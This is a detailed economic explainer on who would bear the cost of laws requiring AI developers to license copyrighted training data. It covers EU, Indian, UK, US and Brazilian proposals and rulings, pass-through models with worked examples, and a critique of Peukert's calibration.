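# Who bears the cost when AI developers must license training data

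## What a licensing mandate is, and what it means to bear its cost

Developers of generative AI train their models on very large collections of text, images, music and video, much of it copyrighted. A licensing mandate is a law that makes developers pay for the copyrighted works they use in training. Writers, musicians and news publishers have asked for such laws, several governments now support them, and in 2026 the head of Europe's best-known AI company proposed one. Most of the public argument is about whether developers ought to pay, which leaves open the economic question of who ends up poorer if they do.

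To work out who bears a cost like this, economists borrow a distinction from the study of taxes. Legal incidence falls on whoever the law requires to hand over the money, and economic incidence falls on whoever ends up worse off once prices, wages, profits and investment have adjusted. Suppose a city charges shops 10 cents for every can of soft drink they sell. The shop sends the money to the city, so the legal incidence is on the shop. If the shop then raises the price of a can by 7 cents, its customers bear 7 of the 10 cents, and the other 3 come out of the shop's profit, its staff's pay or the price it pays the bottler. The city can choose who sends in the tax, but not how much the price changes. Some customers will stop buying the drink, and although they pay none of the tax, the loss of something they enjoyed counts too.

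An AI developer under a licensing mandate is in the shop's position, except that there are more people on either side of it.

### The people along the chain

When a news photograph ends up in a training set, the creator is the photographer. The rightsholder is whoever owns the copyright, which may be the photographer but is often the newspaper or agency that commissioned the picture. A rights aggregator, which licenses many works at once, may operate between the rightsholder and the developer. Aggregators include stock-image platforms, large publishers, and collecting societies, which collect fees for many rightsholders and distribute them. License fees can stop at the aggregator or the rightsholder before reaching the photographer. Rijo (2026) says in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* that licensing under current EU rules pays rightsholders, who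 are not necessarily the authors.

Licensing costs can also fall on the people who finance the developer and the people who use its products. Investors own the profits and absorb the losses. Business customers buy access to a model and build it into their own products, so they can raise their own prices. Subscribers pay a monthly fee, which the developer can raise. Free users pay nothing, but the developer can give them fewer queries, a weaker model or more advertising.

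The same person can be in several of these positions. A novelist who subscribes to a chatbot and has a pension invested in technology shares might gain from a mandate as a creator but lose as a subscriber and as an investor.

### Permission, statutory licence or levy

Under the strictest kind of mandate, the developer must get each rightsholder's consent before training. The two sides negotiate the price, and the rightsholder can refuse. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, calls this an opt-in regime and contrasts it with the EU's opt-out regime, under which developers may use a work unless its owner has reserved the right. The brief also discusses a rebuttable presumption of use, where a court assumes that a developer used a work until the developer shows otherwise. That rule doesn't set a price, but it makes it much easier for a rightsholder to demand payment.

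Under a statutory licence, developers may use works without asking the rightsholder, who cannot refuse but is entitled to payment at a rate set by law or a public authority.

A levy goes further by separating the payment from any particular work. Developers pay a charge on their revenue or products into a fund, and the fund's rules determine who benefits. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a summary of positions from the organisation behind the open licences, describes a levy that would finance a general fund for the "open information ecosystem". It would carry no remuneration right, so an author could not claim a share for the use of her books in training.

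Whichever form a legislature picks, it also has to decide how to calculate the payment.

- A per-unit fee is a fixed sum for each subscriber, query or token sold (a token is the small chunk of text by which developers meter use).
- A revenue royalty is a percentage of the payer's sales.
- A lump-sum fee does not change with how much the developer sells.

This choice strongly affects how much of the cost reaches prices. Most of the detailed proposals so far would charge a percentage of revenue.

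### India's blanket licence

The broadest proposal for a statutory licence comes from India, where a committee under the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) published a working paper in December 2025 recommending a mandatory blanket licence. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and rightsholders could not withhold their works. In return, developers would pay royalties to one central body, at rates set by a government-appointed committee.

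The committee said a second paper would follow in two months, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the committee had still not prepared it.

Meanwhile, the Delhi High Court took a different view from the committee in the news agency ANI's suit against OpenAI. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes the court's July 2026 order as the first Indian decision to consider whether training a language model on copyrighted material infringes copyright. According to Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the court held that developing language models would become economically unviable if training required licences from multiple sources. This is a better argument against required permission than against a blanket licence, whose main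 attraction is that developers don't have to deal with many sources. The order is interim, as the Hindustan Times opinion article *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026) points out, and the final decision could differ.

### The European Union: current law

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis that looks for patterns and other information) unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. For material online, the reservation can take a machine-readable form. Lawyers have argued for years about whether training a generative model counts as text and data mining.

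On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the EU's Court of Justice, gave his advice on a case that Like Company, a Hungarian operator of web portals, brought against Google over its Gemini chatbot. Advocates General are independent advisers who propose a solution before the judges deliberate. The Court's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises his advice. He thinks the Court should decline to answer the questions about training because they are hypothetical, since there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He addressed the questions anyway for completeness, and concluded that the text and data mining exception allows developers, as a general rule, to use protected works for training without payment.

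*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) does not bind the Court, and the judges have yet to rule. Szpunar also warns that he will sometimes express "a provisional view only" on the hypothetical matters. If the judges follow his advice and dismiss the training questions, they may not address training at all.

He was less favourable to Google on the part of the case he considers still open. A chatbot that retrieves a news article and reuses it in an answer may infringe the publisher's rights. That depends on whether the chatbot got around a paywall or similar barrier, and on whether the answer only reports facts or reproduces the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Publishers might therefore be able to charge for retrieval even if they can't charge for training.

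If the Court adopts Szpunar's view of training, current EU copyright law will give rightsholders no general claim to payment for it. They could still reserve their rights and try to sell licences. Any broader claim to payment would need new legislation.

### The European Union: proposals for a new law

Pressure for that legislation has been building all year. The European Parliament voted on 10 March for what Euronews called a "permanent" fix (*EU Parliament votes for 'permanent' fix for AI copyright*, 2026). The Commission, which drafts EU laws, then ran a consultation from 29 September to 3 November. Its notice, *La Commission sollicite un retour d'information sur les défis*, lists AI's use of protected content as one of four topics, alongside live-event piracy, payments to music performers and producers, and copyright in scientific research. The Commission has not yet committed to any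 action.

Many member states want it to go faster. *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (Euronews, 2026) reported eleven on 17 November. *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hesse, 2026) reported fifteen, including France, Poland and Spain, when culture ministers met in Brussels three days later. On 3 December, *UE / Droit d'auteur* (Satellifacts, 2026) reported that thirteen were calling for a revision that would oblige AI companies to pay creators. The exact number matters less than the support of several of the EU's largest members. A draft law may arrive in the first half of 2027, according to *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (Mills, 2026).

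The proposal that drew the most attention came from Mistral, a French AI developer that would itself have to pay. In March 2026 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called in the *Financial Times* for a levy on the revenue of every commercial provider of AI models in Europe, including foreign ones. A Mistral executive told AFP that the company had in mind 1.0 to 1.5% of revenue. At that rate, a developer with €100 million of European revenue would owe €1 million to €1.5 million a year. The money would go into a European fund for new content and the cultural sector.

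In exchange, developers would be protected from liability for training on material accessible online. Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* quotes Mensch as saying the levy would not replace licensing agreements, which he expects to grow "for usage beyond training". Mistral had its own reasons to favor this bargain. It complains that American rivals work under far more permissive copyright rules, and a month earlier the French outlet Mediapart had accused it of training on works such as *Harry Potter*. Mistral replied that it respects opt-outs, but that popular works are copied so often online that they are hard to exclude completely.

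Open Future, a European think tank, published a more detailed scheme on 10 November after consulting the developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes that companies selling access to models in the EU would pay a percentage of their EU revenue from those sales into a single fund, wherever they had trained the models. Rightsholders could no longer opt publicly available content out of training. Paywalled content would stay outside the scheme, and its owners could still license it. Research would be exempt, and so would open-source models until somebody sells access to them.

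The two plans differ most in what creators get. Mensch's fund would invest in new work, and nothing in his outline gives writers a claim when a model trains on their existing work. Open Future's plan would create that claim in law. Creators could not sign it away, and collecting societies would have to administer it. Most of its fund would go to creators and rightsholders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to libraries, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. Open Future presents the plan as a basis for discussion and does not specify the size of the shares.

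In late November, Germany's government proposed that AI providers pay when their systems generate content in the EU that competes with human work. Cornelißen (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*, explains that a rightsholder who sues over training has to prove that the developer used her work, which she can usually do only if the work is recognisable in the output, and that it may be unclear which country's law applies. A charge on generation inside the EU avoids both problems. However, it fits the idea of a licensing mandate only loosely, because the payment no longer depends on what the developer copied. Germany had not published the proposal when Cornelißen wrote, and Mills reports that it leaves open how to calculate the fee and who would decide what counts as competition.

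### The United Kingdom, the United States and Brazil

*Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) notes that the UK's Copyright Licensing Agency is developing a collective licence for AI training with two bodies that represent authors and publishers. Developers could buy this licence, but it would not be mandatory.

The United States has neither a licensing mandate nor a statutory exception for training, so courts decide case by case whether training is fair use, weighing four factors. Kochetkov describes a split in the rulings. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), the court held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the same year, another court rejected the defence and recognised a licensing market for training data. Anthropic later agreed to pay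 $1.5 billion to settle with authors, so developers can end up paying very large sums even without a mandate.

Brazil's Senate took a step towards a licensing mandate in December 2024, when it passed an AI bill with a duty to pay rightsholders for works used in training. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which must also approve it.

### Worse off than what?

This legal uncertainty makes the economic incidence of a payment hard to determine, because a cost has to be measured against some alternative. If European courts adopt Szpunar's reading, the developer that would owe €1 million to €1.5 million a year under Mistral's levy could otherwise have trained on most of the open web for free, so nearly all of the levy is a new cost that somebody must bear. If the courts decide instead that training needs permission, the developer would otherwise face licence fees or damages, which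 could be much larger than the levy. The levy might then leave the developer better off, and the losers could be rightsholders who gave up a claim worth more than their share of the fund.

As of early December 2026, no broad licensing mandate appears to be in force anywhere, so nobody has been able to observe how one affects subscription prices, developers' profits or authors' incomes. Every claim about who would bear the cost therefore rests on economic models, or on comparisons with other industries and with older licences and levies.

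## How a licence fee moves through a market

The usual measure of how much of a cost is passed on to buyers is the pass-through rate, the rise in the buyer's price for each dollar of added cost per unit sold. A shop that owes an added 10 cents on each can of soft drink and raises its price by 7 cents has a pass-through rate of 70%. For an AI developer, the rate depends on its rivals, how its customers respond to higher prices, how its own costs change as it grows, and the form of the fee.

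### Many competing developers

Suppose that many developers sell much the same model and none is large enough to move the market price. A law then charges all of them a fixed sum for each subscriber. Two elasticities determine who pays. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%, and the elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers expand when the price they receive rises by 1%. The pass-through rate, which economists write as ρ (rho), is:

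ρ = elasticity of supply / (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand)

The side of the market that responds more to price pays less of the licence fee. For example, if the elasticity of supply is 3 and the elasticity of demand is 1, users pay three quarters of the fee.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies demand among businesses and programmers who buy access to language models through OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure. Its preliminary estimates put the short-run price elasticity just above one, so a 10% price rise would cut use by slightly more than 10%.

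How much supply responds to price depends on computing capacity. If developers can always rent more chips at the same price, supply is almost infinitely elastic and users pay the whole fee. If every data centre is full, supply barely responds to price. With a supply elasticity of 0.5 and a demand elasticity of 1, users would pay a third of the fee. The higher price drives away some users, which frees scarce chips and lowers marginal cost (the cost of serving one more user or query, which for AI is mostly computing). That saving offsets part of the fee.

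### A single developer

Now suppose one developer is the only seller in the market. At a monthly price of p dollars, it attracts (40 − p) million subscribers, so nobody subscribes at $40 and each $1 cut in the price adds a million subscribers. Each subscriber costs $8 a month to serve.

The developer's most profitable price is $24. At that price, it has 16 million subscribers and makes $16 on each, or $256 million a month. At $23 or $25 it would make $255 million.

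If the developer's marginal cost rises by $1, its best price becomes $24.50, so it passes on half. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a report for the UK's Office of Fair Trading, explains why. A monopolist like this developer adds subscribers until the next one brings in only as much as she costs to serve. She brings in less than the price she pays, because the developer has to lower its price for everybody to attract her. When demand is a straight line, this extra revenue rises by $2 for every $1 the developer adds to its price, so it only has to add 50 cents to match a $1 rise in marginal cost.

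The pass-through rate is 50% for every straight-line demand curve, steep or flat, as long as marginal cost is constant. If marginal cost rises with output, the rate is lower. In the example, if each extra million subscribers added 50 cents to marginal cost, the rate would be 40%.

The pass-through rate can exceed 100% when demand is curved. Suppose that, at any price, a 1% increase reduces the developer's sales by 2%. Its most profitable price is then exactly twice its marginal cost. If that cost rises from $3 to $4, the price rises from $6 to $8, so users pay $2 more for a $1 increase in cost.

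The developer didn't charge $8 before because, at a marginal cost of $3, the customers it would have lost at that price were worth keeping. At a marginal cost of $4, those customers are less profitable. The customers who remain after a price rise are also no quicker to leave than before, whereas with straight-line demand they would be. The developer still earns less profit than it did before because it has lost so many sales.

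The curvature of demand depends on how widely users differ in what they would pay. In *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (2012, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2013), Weyl and Fabinger expect strongly curved demand for niche products that a few people prize and most barely want, and the opposite for products that save everybody about the same amount of money. AI products could fall into either group. A general assistant may save most office workers a similar number of hours, while a coding agent may be worth $20 a month to a hobbyist and thousands to a software company.

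They also consider a product for which people would pay in proportion to their income. Given the distribution of income among high earners, their formula gives a pass-through rate of 150 to 300% for a monopolist with constant marginal cost. Demand among low and middle earners would be much less curved, so the rate would be lower. These rates are illustrations, and RBB found little empirical work that estimates the curvature of demand for any product.

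### Splitting the loss between users and developers

When the price of a service rises, some users pay more and others give up the service. Economists measure both losses as a fall in consumer surplus, which is what users would have been willing to pay for a service minus what they do pay.

In a perfectly competitive market, the combined loss to users and developers from a small licence fee equals the fee. Under monopoly, the combined loss is larger. The monopolist had already chosen its most profitable price, so if it raises that price slightly, it loses as much from the subscribers who leave as it gains from those who stay. It therefore bears about the whole fee, and the higher price is an additional loss to users.

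Weyl and Fabinger present a formula that covers both cases and everything in between:

users' loss / developers' loss = ρ / (1 − (1 − θ)ρ)

Here θ (theta) is the conduct parameter, which places a market between perfect competition (0) and monopoly (1). If several equal firms sell the same product and compete by choosing how much to supply, θ is 1 divided by the number of firms. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2021), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, later corrected the paper's formulas for price discrimination and for outside supply entering a market. Their corrections don't concern the split of a fee.

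With straight-line demand and constant marginal cost, the ratio of users' losses to developers' losses is half the number of developers. With one developer, users lose half as much as the developer. With two, users and developers lose equally, and with four, users lose twice as much. The pass-through rate is 50% with one developer, 67% with two and 80% with four.

Competition usually shifts the burden towards users, but this depends on how costs change with output. Ritz (2023), in *Does competition increase pass-through?*, shows that if marginal cost rises even modestly with output, more competition lowers the pass-through rate, at least in the normal case where the rate is below 100%. A shortage of chips could make AI developers' marginal costs rise in this way.

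All of this assumes that every developer owes the fee. A developer that pays alone risks losing customers to rivals that don't. In RBB's version of the model with firms that choose how much to supply, the share of one firm's cost increase that reaches the market price is the industry-wide rate divided by the number of firms. With four developers, the price would rise by 20 cents for each dollar of added cost if only one paid, compared with 80 cents if all four did. Plans with exemptions would also leave only some developers paying. Open Future would exempt open-source models until somebody sells access to them, and Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models already cost 90% less than closed ones of comparable intelligence. The more easily users can switch to an exempt model, the more of the fee the paying developers have to absorb.

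### Royalty, per-subscriber fee or lump sum

The table shows how much the form of the payment matters for the monopolist with 16 million subscribers. It compares a 5% royalty on revenue, a fee of $1.21 per subscriber (the amount the royalty collects from each one), and a lump sum equal to the royalty's total. All amounts are monthly.

| Charge | Price | Subscribers | Money raised | Developer's loss | Users' loss |
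|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $24.00 | 16.0 million | none | none | none |
| 5% revenue royalty | $24.21 | 15.8 million | $19.1 million | $19.2 million | $3.3 million |
| $1.21 per subscriber | $24.61 | 15.4 million | $18.6 million | $19.0 million | $9.5 million |
| Lump sum | $24.00 | 16.0 million | $19.1 million | $19.1 million | none |

The developer loses almost the same amount each time. Users lose nearly three times as much under the per-subscriber fee as under the royalty, even though the fee raises slightly less money. To raise the full $19.1 million, the fee would have to be $1.24, which would cost users $9.7 million.

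A lump-sum licence fee does not change the price the developer charges, because the developer owes the same amount at any price. The most profitable price is therefore the same with or without the fee.

The royalty takes a little algebra. If the developer pays a share r of its revenue and has a marginal cost of c, its profit on each subscriber is:

(1 − r)p − c = (1 − r) × (p − c/(1 − r))

The factor (1 − r) in front shrinks profit by the same proportion at every price, so it doesn't affect which price is best. The rest of the expression is the profit of a developer that owes no royalty but has a marginal cost of c/(1 − r) instead of c. Adachi and Fabinger (2017) call this the effective marginal cost in *Multi-Dimensional Pass-Through and Welfare Measures under Imperfect Competition*. In the example it rises from $8 to $8.42. The monopolist passes on half of those 42 cents, which is the 21-cent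 increase in the table.

If the marginal cost c is zero, c/(1 − r) is also zero, so a royalty at any rate r below 100% doesn't change the best price. The developer and the fund each take a percentage of the same revenue, so the price that maximizes total revenue also maximizes what each receives.

Llobet and Padilla (2014) reach this result for patents in *The Optimal Scope of the Royalty Base in Patent Licensing*. They conclude that royalties on revenue are especially good for consumers when most of a product's costs are fixed. Qualcomm, which earns a large part of its income from patent royalties, helped fund their work, but the zero-cost result follows from the algebra above regardless of who funded the work.

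Users bear the full royalty when competition has pushed the price down to marginal cost. A developer that charges $8 and has costs of $8 has no profit to give up, so a 5% royalty forces its price up to $8.42, and the extra 42 cents equal the royalty it owes. With four equal developers in the market, the price would start at $14.40 and rise by 34 cents, a little under half of the royalty on each subscription. The monopolist's users pay about a sixth of the royalty, but they were already paying $24 for something that costs $8 to provide.

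Adachi and Fabinger's results also imply that the pass-through rate of a small royalty equals the pass-through rate of a per-unit fee multiplied by marginal cost as a share of the price. For the monopolist, that is one half times one third, or one sixth.

### Marginal cost in the AI business

To apply this rule to real developers, we need to know how much of their price goes on serving users. Few publish anything close to this, but Anthropic had to disclose its accounts when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion, or 48 cents per dollar of revenue. The computing costs include training new models, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). Training doesn't become more expensive when another customer signs up, so the cost of serving customers must be lower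 than 48 cents.

If marginal cost is at most about half of the price, a revenue royalty should pass through to prices at no more than about half the rate of a per-unit fee. The one-half figure for marginal cost is a rough ceiling based on one company in one quarter, and it leaves out smaller costs such as payment processing. That share also changes fast. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent more on computing than it earned in revenue.

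A royalty's effect could also depend on whether a developer has spare computing capacity. Anthropic has signed computing deals worth $630 billion, and Tully reports that it can't cancel 70% of them. When a long contract makes a developer pay for chips whether it uses them or not, serving another user on an idle chip costs very little, and a royalty would hardly affect the price. When all its chips are in use, the developer has to displace someone else or rent more chips to serve another user.

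At the rates now under discussion, price increases would be small. Under Mistral's proposed levy of 1.0 to 1.5% of revenue, the monopolist in the example would raise its $24 price by 4 to 6 cents. A developer with no profit margin would need to charge about 30 cents more for a $20 subscription.

Developers may pass on a 30-cent licence fee even though they rarely charge prices like $20.30. *Focal pricing constraints and pass through of input cost changes* (2026) proves that sticking to certain prices, such as those ending in 9, does not change a firm's expected pass-through rate. Most small cost increases have no effect on such a firm's price, but occasionally one causes the firm to move up to its next price, an increase much larger than the added cost. The fee might leave most subscription prices unchanged and bring forward a $5 increase in a few.

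A developer can also keep its price the same and give paying users less, much as it can with free users. Oxera's *If you don't know, you can pass* (2019) counts a cut in size or quality at an unchanged price as an increase in the effective price.

Many AI developers' customers are businesses with customers of their own. To work out how much of a fee reaches the end of such a chain, RBB multiplies the pass-through rates at each stage. If a developer passes on 80% of a fee to a software company, and the company passes on half of its own cost increase, the company's customers pay 40% of the original fee. A software company facing strongly curved demand could pass on more than its cost increase. At a pass-through rate of 150%, its customers would pay 120% of the original fee.

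These calculations also assume that developers are charging their most profitable price today, which may be wrong. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* takes the simple per-token prices that programmers pay as a sign that developers are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. A developer that prices close to cost to win users has little margin to absorb a fee, so it would behave more like the competitive firm than the monopolist. But a developer with patient investors could absorb the fee for years.

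### Entry, investment and quality

A lump-sum fee appears harmless to users as long as the number of developers stays the same, but in the long run that number may change. In the market with four equal developers and a price of $14.40, each developer makes about $41 million a month before fixed costs. If each spends $30 million of that on training new models, all four are profitable, but a fifth developer would not earn enough to cover its training costs.

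If each developer must pay a lump sum of $10 million a month, all four can still just afford to stay, and the price doesn't change. If the fee is $15 million, the price doesn't change at first, but all four would lose money if none left, so one does. The remaining three then raise the price to $16, which costs users almost $40 million a month. Each of the three now makes about $19 million a month after training costs and the fee, compared with $11 million before the law.

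The numbers are invented, and real markets have firms of different sizes. Still, the same thing can happen with any charge that is large relative to a developer's profit. A flat fee is hardest on small developers because it doesn't shrink with their sales.

A royalty on revenue charges smaller developers less, but it can discourage investment. Suppose a better model would cost $98 million to train and bring in $100 million of extra revenue, with no extra cost of serving users. A 5% royalty would take $5 million of that revenue and turn a $2 million profit into a $3 million loss. The developer then wouldn't train the model, and users would never get it, even though the subscription price hadn't changed.

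But licence fees may also encourage people to create. Llobet and Padilla model a product that needs investment from both an inventor and a manufacturer. Compared with per-unit royalties, revenue royalties move profit from the manufacturer to the inventor, which weakens the manufacturer's incentive to invest and strengthens the inventor's. They find this shift usually worthwhile, except when the inventor's work is much cheaper to encourage than the manufacturer's. A fixed payment can be worse for investment than either royalty if the inventor has all the bargaining power, because the inventor can use it to take the manufacturer's entire profit.

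The model applies only partly to AI. An inventor in the model decides how hard to work after learning what kind of contract to expect, but the books and photographs in today's training sets already exist. A licensing mandate can therefore encourage only future works, and only if the money reaches the people who would make them.

### Buying less data

A payment can also depend on which works a developer trains on, as it would if the law required permission for each work or set a rate per work. The payment is the same whether the model has one million subscribers or sixteen million, so in the short run it affects subscription prices no more than a lump sum does. But the developer can reduce it by using fewer works, which isn't possible with a lump sum.

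Suppose the law sets a rate of $10 per book and a developer has been training on a million books. If 400,000 of them each add less than $10 of value to the model, the developer will drop those and pay $6 million instead of $10 million. This is likely to be common, because the marginal value of any single work in a huge training set is often close to zero, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). If a novelist whose book is one among millions asks for more than a trivial amount, the developer can do without it.

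The developer can also look for replacements, such as public-domain works, which are free, or synthetic text and images generated by another model. *Dream machine* (2026) describes several commercial products with restricted training sets. Adobe trained its Firefly image and video models on licensed stock, openly licensed material and public-domain works. It has faced criticism because the training set also included AI-generated stock images. Getty Images trained its generator only on its own licensed library, and Moonvalley trained a video model on licensed footage.

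These examples are all images and video, so they don't show how good a general language model would be under the same limits. Some works are also much harder to replace than others. No public-domain text covers last week's election, and a synthetic article about it would need a real one to start from. News publishers and owners of specialised archives should therefore be able to negotiate higher fees than the average novelist or photographer.

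Whether substitution leaves a rightsholder worse off depends on what she had before. If developers were using her book for free, she loses only the payment she hoped for when they drop it. If she had been selling them a licence for $4, a legal minimum of $10 could lose her the sale. Users may also be worse off, because a model trained on less material may give worse answers.

Rightsholders can protect themselves by licensing their works together. A developer that can do without one novel may not be able to do without all recent fiction, so a collecting society with a whole catalogue can charge for value that no single author could. But if several owners each hold an indispensable catalogue, they may each set a high price. Llobet and Padilla describe this problem as royalty stacking, in which each owner ignores the sales that the others lose because of its royalty, and the total ends up higher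 than a single owner of everything would choose. They find that the problem is worse when royalties are charged per unit than when they are charged on revenue.

A levy on revenue removes the incentive to drop works, because the developer owes the same amount whether it trains on a million books or none. It therefore has no financial reason to prefer public-domain or synthetic material, but it also has no reason to pay more for a better book.

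## The case that users pay

Christian Peukert, an economist and professor at the University of Lausanne, makes the most detailed argument that users would bear the cost of a licensing mandate. In *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025), an analysis requested by the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, he finds that copyright royalties are "largely borne by end users, not AI firms". He still recommends a statutory licence because he expects users to get more out of it than they pay in. CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, repeats in its summary of the study that consumers would bear most of the costs.

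Peukert starts from how much users already gain. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis offered people real money to give up AI services, and from their answers estimated US consumer surplus at about $97 billion a year, compared with industry revenue of about $7 billion. Developers collect so little of the value that they have little to give up, while most users could pay much more and still want the product.

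### How the model works

In Peukert's model, the most that any user would pay for AI is A dollars. A depends on the works that developers can train on:

A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

D is the stock of existing works, and σ (sigma) is the share of it that the law leaves available. The exponent γ (gamma) makes A fall by a larger percentage than the available data does. At his value of 2.88, losing 2% of the works lowers A by nearly 6%.

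μ (mu) measures freshness. It equals 1 when creators produce enough new work to replace what has gone out of date, and it falls below 1 when they don't. The exponent m sets how much freshness matters. Peukert uses 0.5, so if new work falls 21% short, A drops by about 11%. Users' gains depend on the square of A, so they drop by about 21%.

Demand is a straight line. Developers pay a share r of their revenue as a royalty, and the price is:

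p = (1 − κ)A / (1 − κr)

Here κ (kappa) is a conduct parameter that runs opposite to Weyl and Fabinger's θ. A κ close to 1 means strong competition and low prices.

Suppose A is $400 and κ is 0.988, which is close to his calibration. Without a royalty, the price is $4.80. A 50% royalty raises it to $9.49. The developer keeps half of that, $4.74, which is only 6 cents less than before, while the user pays $4.69 more.

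The royalties go into a fund that pays creators for new work, after a 10% deduction for administration. Once the fund is large enough to keep μ at 1, a higher royalty no longer improves the quality of AI. It only raises prices and moves more money to creators and administrators. Peukert therefore wants the lowest royalty that sustains enough new work.

### Five policies compared

Peukert calibrates the model mainly with American data and compares several policies. Total welfare is what users, developers and creators gain, minus the costs of administration and of producing the extra works. Under a statutory licence, it is $98.8 billion a year. Users gain $96.7 billion and developers $2.3 billion. Creators receive $2.2 billion in royalties, but nearly all of it covers the cost of producing the extra works, so they gain $3 million. Administration costs $0.24 billion.

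| Policy | Total welfare ($ billion a year) | Users' gain ($ billion a year) | Royalty as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | 98.8 | 96.7 | about 51% |
| Bargained licensing | 84.6 | 54.9 | about 97% |
| Exception without payment | 79.8 | about 78 | none |
| Exception with opt-out | 73.9 | about 72 | none |
| Creators' preferred rate | 63.6 | 25.0 | about 99% |

The royalty shares and the two approximate figures for users follow from his formulas and other totals. Under the statutory licence, for example, administration costs $0.243 billion, which is 10% of royalties, so developers must pay $2.43 billion in royalties. They keep $2.3 billion, so the royalty is slightly more than half of their sales.

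The best royalty is more than 30 times the rate of Mistral's proposed levy. Peukert calls it "modest", but it is modest only compared with the other two royalties.

In the row for bargained licensing, developers and rightsholders have equal bargaining power, but developers still agree to pay 97 cents of every dollar. They have little reason to resist because, in the model, they can recover nearly all of it from users. Compared with the statutory licence, developers lose about $1 billion a year, while users, who take no part in the negotiation, lose almost $42 billion. The high royalty alone can explain users' loss, even if developers can still train on every work.

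The European Parliament has leaned towards bargaining, which is the more expensive option for users if Peukert's model is right. In a reader's comment under Wolters Kluwer's *European Parliament Study Recommends Statutory Licensing as the Optimal Copyright Framework*, Anne Bergman-Tahon objected that 460 of 610 members had just voted for a report calling for voluntary licensing.

His totals appear to subtract administrative costs twice, once from creators' income and again from total welfare. Subtracting them once would cut the statutory licence's lead over bargaining from $14.2 billion to about $10.6 billion, but wouldn't change the policies' ranking.

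In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) presents another model, in which a mechanism applied after the fact, like fair use in the United States, can produce higher expected welfare than traditional copyright regimes.

### Paying more and still gaining

In Peukert's model, users pay for the statutory licence but still end up better off than if developers trained for free. If a copyright exception lets developers train without paying, creators produce less, AI becomes more out of date, and users gain about $78 billion. Under the statutory licence, users gain $96.7 billion. They pay roughly $2.4 billion a year more than they would for equally good AI without a royalty, but avoid a loss of about $21 billion from stale data.

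An opt-out makes the free exception worse, because it removes some works from the training data and nobody pays for new ones. Peukert assumes that about 2% of rightsholders opt out, based on a study of LAION, a large public collection of images and captions.

The gain to users depends on whether creators produce less when developers use their work without payment, and whether payment would reverse this. Peukert and his colleagues found some evidence of the first by studying the photo platform Unsplash, which released images for commercial AI research. Uploads by photographers whose work was in the release fell by about 21% relative to uploads by photographers whose work wasn't. Peukert cites three other studies of image platforms, two of which also found drops of about 20%.

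All four studies cover stock images, and Peukert acknowledges that none can establish whether creators were responding to lost income. Some may have been angry or worried about competition from AI images, and a royalty might not bring them back. For the second claim, he relies on older evidence from other fields, such as a rise in the number and quality of new operas after parts of Italy adopted copyright under Napoleon.

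If payment didn't increase the supply of new work, or if AI stayed just as useful without it, users would pay the $2.4 billion and get nothing for it.

### Why the model makes users pay

Peukert's answer to who pays comes almost entirely from his choice of κ. If p₀ is the price without a royalty, his price formula rearranges to:

p − p₀ = κ × r × p

The left side is the price increase, and r × p is the royalty on each sale. Users therefore pay a share κ of the royalty, whether r is 1% or 50%. This share is the pass-through rate, and Peukert sometimes calls it that.

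His formulas also determine how the loss is split between users and developers. For a given quality of AI, users lose κ/(2(1 − κ)) dollars for every dollar developers lose. When κ is 0.988, the value in his appendix, that is about $41, so users bear about 98% of the combined loss.

He derived 0.988 by choosing A and κ so that the model matched the estimated consumer surplus and revenue of about $2.25 billion, not by observing how AI prices respond to costs. To estimate revenue, he took OpenAI's $12 billion a year worldwide, assigned 15% to the United States because about 15% of users are there, and scaled the result up because ChatGPT had about 80% of the market. The reported results fit the same κ, since users' $96.7 billion is about 42 times what AI firms earn.

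This method gives a high κ for almost any product that people value at much more than they pay. The $7 billion revenue figure would give a κ of about 0.97. Even if developers earned as much as users gained, κ would be two thirds. But a product can be cheap relative to its value for many reasons, including free versions and investors who subsidise growth, so its price is weak evidence of whether a royalty would raise that price.

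The formula also leaves out the cost of serving users, and a developer with no such cost should pass none of a revenue royalty on to them. In the earlier example of a single developer, where nobody subscribes at $40, the most profitable price would be $20 if serving users were free, which corresponds to a κ of one half. If the developer then owed a 10% royalty, under Peukert's formula it would charge $21.05. It would keep $359 million a month at that price, compared with $360 million if it left the price at $20.

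More competition doesn't solve the problem. If serving users were free, it would take about 82 equal developers, each choosing how much to supply, to push the price as low as it is in Peukert's calibration. Those developers wouldn't pass on the royalty to users either. That much competition is also hard to reconcile with his estimate that one service had 80% of the market.

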